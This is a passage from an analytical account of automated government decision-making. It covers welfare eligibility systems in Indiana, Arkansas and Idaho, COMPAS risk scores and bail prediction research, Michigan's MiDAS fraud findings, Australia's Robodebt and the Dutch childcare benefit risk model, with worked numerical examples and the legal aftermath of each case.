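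The Nation reports that by 2009 more than a million people in Indiana had lost benefits or failed to get them, and that denials were up 54 percent on the previous three years. Some of those denials were surely correct, and a recession would have raised the number anyway. The wording of the refusals is better evidence of what was wrong. Refusals for "failure to cooperate" blamed applicants for missing papers that the agency might have lost, and allowed the agency to turn people down without deciding whether they were poor enough to qualify.

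The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process because they did not give the precise reason for a denial, according to Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the court system's digest of the ruling. Letting applicants work out the reason for themselves was "no process at all". But the court allowed the agency to keep refusing food stamps to people who failed to cooperate. It also held that a disabled applicant must get reasonable help with her claim, though not necessarily from a caseworker.

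By then Daniels had admitted that the experiment had failed. Federal officials had complained of wrongful disenrolments and long delays, and in October 2009 the state cancelled the contract and moved decisions back to local offices, where applicants could again meet staff. The state and IBM sued each other on the same day. The trial judge wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case" and blamed both, but awarded money to IBM (Law360, 2012). The appeal courts decided that IBM had seriously breached the contract. In 2017 another judge set the state's damages at $128 million, against about $50 million that it owed IBM for fees and equipment, according to *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017), an announcement by the state's lawyers, Barnes & Thornburg. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages (Case Clips, 2019).

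Indiana could therefore sue the contractor and use the contract's detailed standards to prove its case. The contract did much less for the applicants. The damages compensated the state, whose own officials had praised and extended the system while they knew about the delays.

### Care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for helpers who bathe, dress and feed disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse decided how many hours of help each person needed. The state then introduced a formula. Nurses still asked a long list of questions, but a program used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored a three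 instead of a four on a single question. A lawyer for several of the people affected recalled that when they asked why, the nurses answered, "It's not me; it's the computer."

The state argued that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs, which is an injustice when money is limited. The formula was consistent but partly wrong, and the errors came to light because claimants sued and their lawyers could make the people responsible explain it under oath. The contractor had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) cites the October 2016 testimony of Brant Fries, a designer of the original method. A federal judge required better explanations of the cuts. In 2018 a state judge struck the formula down because Arkansas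 had adopted it without properly telling the public that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement.

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, predicting each person's costs from records of what other people's care had cost. When budgets fell sharply and families asked how the formula worked, the state said it was a trade secret. A judge ordered the state to hand over the formula, which was a spreadsheet. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the families, said the designers had thrown out about two thirds of the records because of mistakes and nonsensical entries. The state's own tests had also shown regional differences that nobody could explain. In 2016 a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and the state later agreed to develop a new one.

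The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) includes lack of due process and lack of public consultation among the grounds for challenge. Both concern how a state adopts and explains a formula. A state that announces a strict formula, tests it and explains each result can probably keep it. Arkansas introduced a new assessment system in 2019.

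Four troubled systems are not a fair sample of what governments run. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) objects that critics keep citing the same disasters, above all Michigan's unemployment fraud system, and says that for every horror story there will be a success story. He also thinks that most arguments about government AI are versions of the old debate over expert judgement and statistical prediction. Criminal courts have produced better evidence on that question than benefits offices have.

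### State v. Loomis

COMPAS, a commercial descendant of Burgess's parole table, uses a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to score the risk of reoffending from one to ten. In *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms*, Wenzelburger studied why officials in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, adopted it. From documents and interviews, he concluded that they liked it because it replaced a guess about a stranger with a statistical risk, and because it protected them from blame if somebody they released did harm. The study covers only one county, but it offers more direct evidence of a private motive than the benefits cases do. Other researchers have looked for the same motive in the bail decisions of Kentucky judges.

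In 2013 another Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had accused of driving the car in a shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five more under supervision. He appealed, arguing that he could not check the score because its formula was secret, that it described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

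The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, for example in deciding whether a low-risk offender could stay out of prison or what conditions to set for probation. They could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also ordered that any sentencing report containing the scores must warn the judge that:

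- the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs each factor;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it to help prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

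These warnings are sensible, but it is hard to know how a judge should apply them. A judge who has been told to be careful with a score of eight still doesn't know whether it should have been a six. The rule about independent reasons is also easy to satisfy, since a judge who has seen the score can nearly always find other reasons for the same sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, which may be true, but no one could test it. Frank Mazur, the Illinois prisoner from Burgess's time, could at least have counted his own points. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin justices, complained that when the court asked how COMPAS worked, the lawyers on both sides had few answers.

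The warning about minorities refers to a dispute that began a few weeks before the ruling, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk but only 23.5 percent of white ones. The company replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group will reoffend and 30 of every 100 in another, and that the tool flags 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. If 60 percent of those flagged in each group reoffend, the tool has wrongly flagged 24 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 48 percent, but only 12 of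 the 70 in the second, or 17 percent. Mathematicians proved that no score can be fair in both senses unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. The data cannot settle that choice, particularly since they record arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

### Bail in New York

The best evidence for risk scores came from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Judges released nearly three quarters of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained a model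 on each defendant's charge, record and age, and tested it on other cases. Judges had released almost half of the one percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

It is harder to show that the model would have done better overall, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Burgess had faced the same gap in his parole records. Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who saw similar defendants because the court's timetable largely determined who got which case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 830 people, of whom 130 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 730, of whom 100 fail to appear. The model then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 830. If 50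 of those 100 had failed to appear, jailing all 100 would leave 730 people free, the same number as the strict judge released, but with 80 failures instead of 100. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 830 and the court recorded what they did. In the real data, too, the model's selections were better than those of the stricter judges.

This method can only test which additional defendants to jail. To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the city could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. That reduction in jailing would have meant roughly 80,000 fewer detentions over five years. The researchers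 calculated that the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The assumption favours the model if judges had good reasons that the records left out, such as a defendant having just bought a one-way ticket abroad. Under less favourable assumptions, the gains shrank but did not vanish. The researchers also trained a second model only to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them. That suggests judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from seeing defendants in person. Anyone who opposes risk scores in bail courts has to explain why tens of thousands of people should wait in jail because judges are inconsistent.

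But the study simulated a court in which the model decides, whereas real judges can overrule a score. Grove and Meehl had known of no study that isolated deliberate overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, did so for bail judges who were shown a score. Nine in ten did worse than the score when they overrode it. The other tenth did better, so a blanket ban on overrides would also have prevented some good decisions.

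### Changes since 2018

New York's figures are out of date, because the city introduced a new release score in 2019 and state law ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies from January 2020. In November 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores. By contrast, a law of December 2018 required federal prisons to score every prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the score affects how early a prisoner can leave.

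Some benefits agencies are moving from rules that programmers write to systems that learn the rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI, and that one claimed its system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Clearing a backlog that fast would greatly help people who have waited months for food stamps, if the decisions were right. Colorado's programmers could open a table, find the line that took Medicaid away from cancer patients and correct it. A system that learned its rules from examples may have no such line, and the agency then has to look for mistakes by running cases with known answers, which Colorado failed to do in 2004.

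## Automated debts and fraud findings in Michigan and Australia, 2013 to 2026

The systems in Colorado and Indiana harmed people mostly by refusing benefits. Michigan used its automated unemployment system to accuse people of fraud over benefits they had already spent, then took the money back with a heavy penalty. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013 to replace a mainframe about thirty years old.

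### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported to the agency with the wages their employers reported. Carl Novak, a hypothetical roofer, earns 1,300 dollars a week for the first six weeks of the year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the next seven weeks and truthfully reports no wages. But his employer reports wages by the quarter, so the agency has a single figure of 7,800 dollars. The program spread such figures evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks, so Mr Novak appears to have hidden 600 dollars in each of the seven weeks he claimed benefits.

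A mismatch like this is a good reason to ask questions, but fraud also requires that the claimant knew his statement was false. To establish this, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information and why he had thought he was entitled to benefits. One possible answer was "I needed the money", which is true of nearly everyone who claims unemployment benefit. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the program entered a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. He then had thirty days to appeal, but could do so only if he knew about the finding. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the state's Auditor General told the agency to explain better to people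 why it was accusing them.

The claimant had to repay the benefits and also owed a penalty of four times their value, the highest in the country according to Government Technology. If Mr Novak drew 300 dollars a week for seven weeks, having done nothing wrong, he would owe 2,100 dollars in benefits and 8,400 in penalties, before interest. The agency could take the money from his tax refunds and from his wages in his next job.

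Officials refused to explain why the program had falsely accused at least 20,000 people. They would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had garbled data while moving it from the old mainframe. Records indicated that they should have known of a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the program make findings alone. The program also spread wages over a quarter, which would have produced false accusations even with perfect data.

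Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93 percent wrong. That rate covers only the reviewed cases, though people often apply it to all of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92 percent, because judges upheld only 8 percent of fraud findings on appeal. But innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so that figure overstates how often the system was wrong.

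Appeals were slow. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One advocate complained that people took time off work and travelled to a hearing, only for the judge to dismiss the case when they got there.

By August 2017 Governor Rick Snyder had named new leaders for the agency, and it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds did not compensate people for what they went through while the state held their money. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, had sued in 2015 with others in his position. The agency argued that he had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from when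 the state took his money, not from when it sent the notice. In 2022 the court held 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October. WEMU (2024) reported that the state was replacing MiDAS with a system from Deloitte, and that the agency's director called the change "a high stakes game" because of the false fraud findings.

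### A year's pay divided by twenty-six

Australia's government averaged wages over whole years and applied the method to far more people. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, under several official titles from 2015 to 2019. The department paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes with power to compel evidence, explained how it worked. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her overview, which describes these steps:

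1. The department compared the yearly pay that an employer had reported to the tax office with the pay that the recipient had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, it wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given.
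4. For each fortnight on benefits in which this average was high enough to reduce the payment, the program counted the reduction as an overpayment.
5. The department could add a 10 percent penalty and collect the debt from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or through debt collectors.

Suppose a fruit packer named Leah Byrne earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December. The packing shed then closes, and she lives on a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight until June. In this example, recipients may earn 100 dollars a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each additional dollar. Her employer reports that she earned 26,000 dollars in the July-to-June financial year.

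| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the program assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit the program considered correct | Not relevant | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

The program subtracts 100 dollars from 1,000 and halves the rest, for a reduction of 450 dollars a fortnight. Over thirteen fortnights this makes a debt of 5,850 dollars, which the penalty raises to 6,435. She actually owes nothing. She declared her income honestly, and her employer's total was also correct. The only false figure is the 1,000 dollars a fortnight, which she never earned.

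If the employer had entered the dates July to December, the program would have divided the income by thirteen fortnights and found no debt, but employers could enter the whole financial year. Exact dates would not have helped a waiter who earned 1,600 dollars one fortnight and nothing the next. The program would have averaged his income to 800 dollars a fortnight, so he would appear to have claimed too much in the second.

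Under the Social Security Act 1991, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Parliament wanted to support people when they had little income. It had not chosen a yearly test, though a government could reasonably prefer one and expect Ms Byrne to save in October for March, just as the housing rule in Mrs Dale's case averaged income over three months. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote a report for the royal commission, argues on Austaxpolicy that averaging contradicts the policies of successive governments since the 1980s. He adds that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year differ.

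### What the old checks had done

Comparing tax records with benefit records was an established and sensible practice. Before Robodebt, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give details of each payment. Staff sometimes averaged income, but usually when the recipient agreed that the result was about right.

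Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken more than forty years, so the plan depended on leaving officers out of the reviews. Human Services expected to recover 1.1 billion dollars from these cases, or about 1,270 dollars each. Holmes doubted the estimate's assumptions that a discrepancy usually meant a debt and that plenty of debts remained after officers had already worked through the most promising files.

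Recipients now had to do the work that officers had done. Previously, the department had to find out what Ms Byrne earned in March before it could claim a debt, but now she had to prove, up to five years later, that she had earned nothing. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, also describes this reversal of the burden of proof.

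Failing to respond counted against people here too. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent got in touch. Holmes concluded that officials could have expected the system to raise averaged debts against most of the people it was meant to contact. People who did log on could also have their income averaged. If Ms Byrne correctly confirmed that she had earned 26,000 dollars that year, she got no on-screen warning that the program would then average it.

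Australian staff left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Dutch traffic fines agency had done the same in the 1990s. In Australia the purpose was plainly to save money, since each call would have reduced the savings.

According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the department claimed 1.7 billion dollars from 453,000 people and, at the scheme's peak in 2017, sent 20,000 debt notices a week, when officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. *Robodebt* also reports that the royal commission estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost the government 565 million dollars more than it brought in.

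### How the scheme got past the lawyers

Officials in Human Services devised the scheme while ministers were looking for savings. Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, was promising to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015 Human Services sent Morrison a brief that included Social Services' view that the law would have to change. He agreed that the two departments should develop the idea.

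By 3 March the draft proposal for cabinet did not mention averaging or any legal risk. It told ministers that no legislation was necessary and that the department would assess income as before. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, in a package that was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Changing the law would have meant asking parliament to rewrite the rules for benefits people had received years earlier. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved had thought averaging had been dropped, because the number of cases was the same and the expected savings had hardly changed.

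The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew of the 2014 advice.

Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the royal commission had also referred Morrison for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption body found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. He welcomed the finding in a statement quoted in AAP's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*, saying that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice and that the advice had been wrong. This is a strong answer to a charge of dishonesty, because no minister can redo the legal work on every budget proposal.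 It is a weaker answer to Thompson's question of whether the minister could reasonably have known. Morrison had read in February that the law needed changing, and he could have asked why the proposal he took to cabinet in March stated that it did not.

Public criticism grew at the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services still had the 2014 advice, and now had a second piece of advice from its own lawyers, which the royal commission later called incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Serena Wilson, a senior official there, did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The department later supplied both pieces of advice, but falsely explained that the scheme had changed since 2014 and no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption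 Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department, which had paused it for repairs, restarted it. Officials could now answer critics by citing an independent review, although the review relied on false information from the government.

Later warnings stayed in draft. In 2017 Human Services hired the consultants PwC to examine problems with the scheme, but it never received a final report. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that cast serious doubt on the legality of averaging, and the department did not ask for a final version. An official who does not want to act can treat a draft as an opinion the lawyers are still forming. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Social Services direct staff either to have advice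 finalised within three months or to record within that time why they had decided against it.

Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued until 2019 despite many Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions in benefit cases. If the department lost a case and accepted the result, it cancelled that person's debt and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal by the department would have led to a published ruling that other recipients could have cited, so the department could protect the scheme by complying with each decision instead of appealing.

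In September 2019, with two recipients' cases under way in the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government conceded one of the cases, Deanna Amato's, and stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### Whether the algorithm did it

The Robodebt calculation needed only a division, a subtraction and the ordinary benefit rules. A clerk could have done it on paper, and in 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also raised debts from the tax office's figures when people did not respond. The mistake was therefore in the policy before the online system existed. Officials who had read the 2014 advice knew the legal objection, and anyone who had done casual work could have seen the practical one. Nobody needed to understand a statistical model to foresee the result for Ms Byrne, so this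 was not a responsibility gap.

The software added errors of its own. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same job twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. The department had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the full launch in September 2016. Fixing these faults would not have prevented Ms Byrne's bill for 6,435 dollars.

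Automation was nevertheless essential to the harm, because officers could never have checked and pursued so many people without it. When officers had to telephone employers, they averaged income only as a last resort, and mistakes came to light one at a time. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) treat the case as a warning about automated decisions but think the best protection is an ethical culture and accountability systems within institutions. That fits the evidence, since officials had correct legal advice before the program was built and chose not to follow it.

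It is harder to show that officials chose automation so that they could blame it. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Holmes's evidence suggests that officials instead wanted to please ministers who were seeking savings. When the scheme collapsed, the people in charge mostly blamed each other, as Morrison blamed his department, and hardly blamed the computer at all. But the system did protect officials from the public, because people given a wrong debt and no telephone number had nobody to argue with, even if the department had left the number out to save money.

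Governments still have good reason to match records by computer, because people do sometimes under-report their pay and taxpayers are entitled to recover real overpayments. Employers now report each payday's wages to the tax office, so a program can compare actual pay with declared pay without averaging. The royal commission itself accepted that automation could improve government services when done well, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* notes.

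### Repayments and findings about individuals

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and agreed to settle a class action. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) records. The department had to repay about 751 million dollars it had collected. The settlement added 112 million dollars in compensation, shared among several hundred thousand people. The scheme was also linked to a number of suicides.

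When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problem and hidden it. Lawyers for the recipients went back to court, alleging that officials had knowingly acted unlawfully. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation, subject to the court's approval. This is more than four times the compensation in the first settlement, which suggests how much the concealed documents strengthened the recipients' case.

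Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. The commission could fine or demote those still working for the government, but could do little more than criticise the rest.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* gives the commission's reasons, chiefly that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated investigations are oppressive. It later reversed that decision and began investigating in April 2025. A deputy commissioner led the work because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. In March 2026 the commission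 found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains why neither case went to prosecutors. The two had made key admissions under questioning that were inadmissible in a criminal court, and without them there was too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

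The original objection to a new inquiry was mistaken, since the inquiry did produce new admissions. But it examined only whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Many more people helped run the unlawful scheme over four years, and most of them could truthfully say that someone else had approved it. A finding against two officials does not resolve this difficulty, which is known as the problem of many hands.

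### Recommendations on automated decisions

The royal commission listed 57 recommendations. The government counts 56 and says it accepted them all, at least in principle. Its count leaves out the last item, which it rejected and which would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents under freedom of information law. The anti-corruption body reports that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. These changes directly address the deceptions of 2015 and 2017, since the commission wanted any proposal to cabinet to state whether it needs new legislation and to include the legal advice on that.

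Two of the commission's recommendations concern automated decisions in general. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit the systems. The wording required the government only to consider both, and it promised only that in its response of November 2023, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

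Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report from November 2026, says the Australian government had still given no date for a draft law, although its public consultation had closed in January 2025. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research body, warned of another Robodebt and pointed to an aged-care algorithm whose results assessors could not correct.

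In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Holmes was similarly worried, writing that the public service's ability to resist another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. She also asked politicians to stop setting taxpayers against people on benefits, among whom the evidence had shown very little fraud.

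## Dutch fraud scores and English exam grades, 2013 to 2021

Robodebt took officers out of most debt checks. In the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefit, an official decided every case the computer selected, yet the authority still drove thousands of innocent families into debt.

The Netherlands subsidises childcare by paying parents. They estimate their income and the hours they need, and the tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and checks later. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Paying in advance helps a parent who is about to start a job, but it attracts fraudsters, and an honest parent who estimated wrong can end the year owing a large sum. In 2013 the public learned that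 a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The scandal increased the benefits office's existing focus on fraud.

### How the risk model chose people

That year the office's staff built a risk classification model, which they used until November 2019 for childcare and rent benefits. The finance ministry explained it to parliament in a letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already found correct or incorrect, and it identified the features that distinguished them. For example, if mistakes were more common when the childcare was over ten kilometres from home, a long distance raised the score. Other indicators included income, benefit debts, the type of childcare, the number and ages of the children,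 and whether the applicant had a partner. A small personal contribution to the childcare bill often counted heavily, and the people who paid small contributions were low earners.

Each month, before any money went out, the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The score estimated the chance of a mistake, whether or not anyone had meant to cheat, and the average was 0.05. In principle, officials checked every application scoring above 0.8, then as many of the next highest as they had time for.

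One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because in their experience foreigners made more mistakes on the forms. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, while someone with only a foreign nationality got a higher score. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013, but after hearing the office's explanation he said only that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped predict mistakes.

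The data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country legally, but none of the model's indicators measured that. A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, also turned out to be linked to nationality. The indicator's documented purpose was to show how long somebody had been in the Netherlands (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

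That second letter reports that officials checked about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 because the model had selected them. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented, partly because the poorest families receive the largest benefits, but the ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias. Foreign nationality alone never put anyone at the top of the list.

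Inês Duarte, an invented Portuguese cleaner in Rotterdam, raises her children alone and asks for more childcare hours. The model gives her application a score of 0.85. The office keeps paying the old amount while an official checks her file. He doesn't know her score or why the model selected her. Hiding the score may reduce automation bias, since he has no number to defer to. But he also can't tell Ms Duarte what the office suspects, or notice that her nationality contributed to her selection. He asks for invoices and bank statements. If she does not send them, or the office fails to record them properly, he can cut her benefit.

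### Why small mistakes cost so much

Suppose Ms Duarte's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The state pays 10,800 and she owes the remaining 1,200, but she has proof of paying only 1,000. Under a proportionate rule, the state would subsidise 90 percent of the 11,800 euros she can account for and reclaim 180 euros. The benefits office instead read the law to mean that a parent who had not paid her full contribution had no right to any benefit, so it could reclaim the whole 10,800.

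This all-or-nothing rule caused most of the harm. Under a proportionate rule, Ms Duarte's high score would have led to a delay and a small bill. If the office had kept the strict rule but chosen files by lottery, it would still have ruined people, though fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. Even Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which accompanies the campaign group's highly critical report on the model, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

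Other families came under suspicion as a group. In 2013 the tax authority formed a team to pursue organised fraud, which often investigated childcare agencies and the parents who used them. In the best-known case, the office stopped the benefits of about 300 parents in 2014 because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials used nationality here too. In July 2013 one ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities to see whether any group was applying unusually often. The data protection authority could not establish how often anyone ran the search or what came of it, because the employee had deleted the results, citing privacy rules. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations had not used the risk model, but admitted four months later that the model's scores had gone to the team that helped start the investigations.

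Judges could have stopped the strict recoveries, but for years the Council of State, which hears final appeals in benefit cases, accepted the office's reading of the law. A parent could prove that she had paid nearly everything and still lose in court. In October 2019, the Council ruled that the office could take the size of a mistake into account after all.

In 2017 the national ombudsman called the benefits office's approach disproportionately harsh. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the memo. In July 2017 the office told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and it corrected this statement only in April 2019. The data protection authority's chairman said that the tax authority had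 misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

In December 2020 the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") criticised ministers, officials and administrative judges, as well as parliament for passing the law. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry again found fault with all three branches of the state. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that an algorithm went out of control. Ministers did not blame the model either, since few people outside the benefits office knew it existed.

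### Resignation and compensation

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for the misuse of nationality data, so one part of the state paid another.

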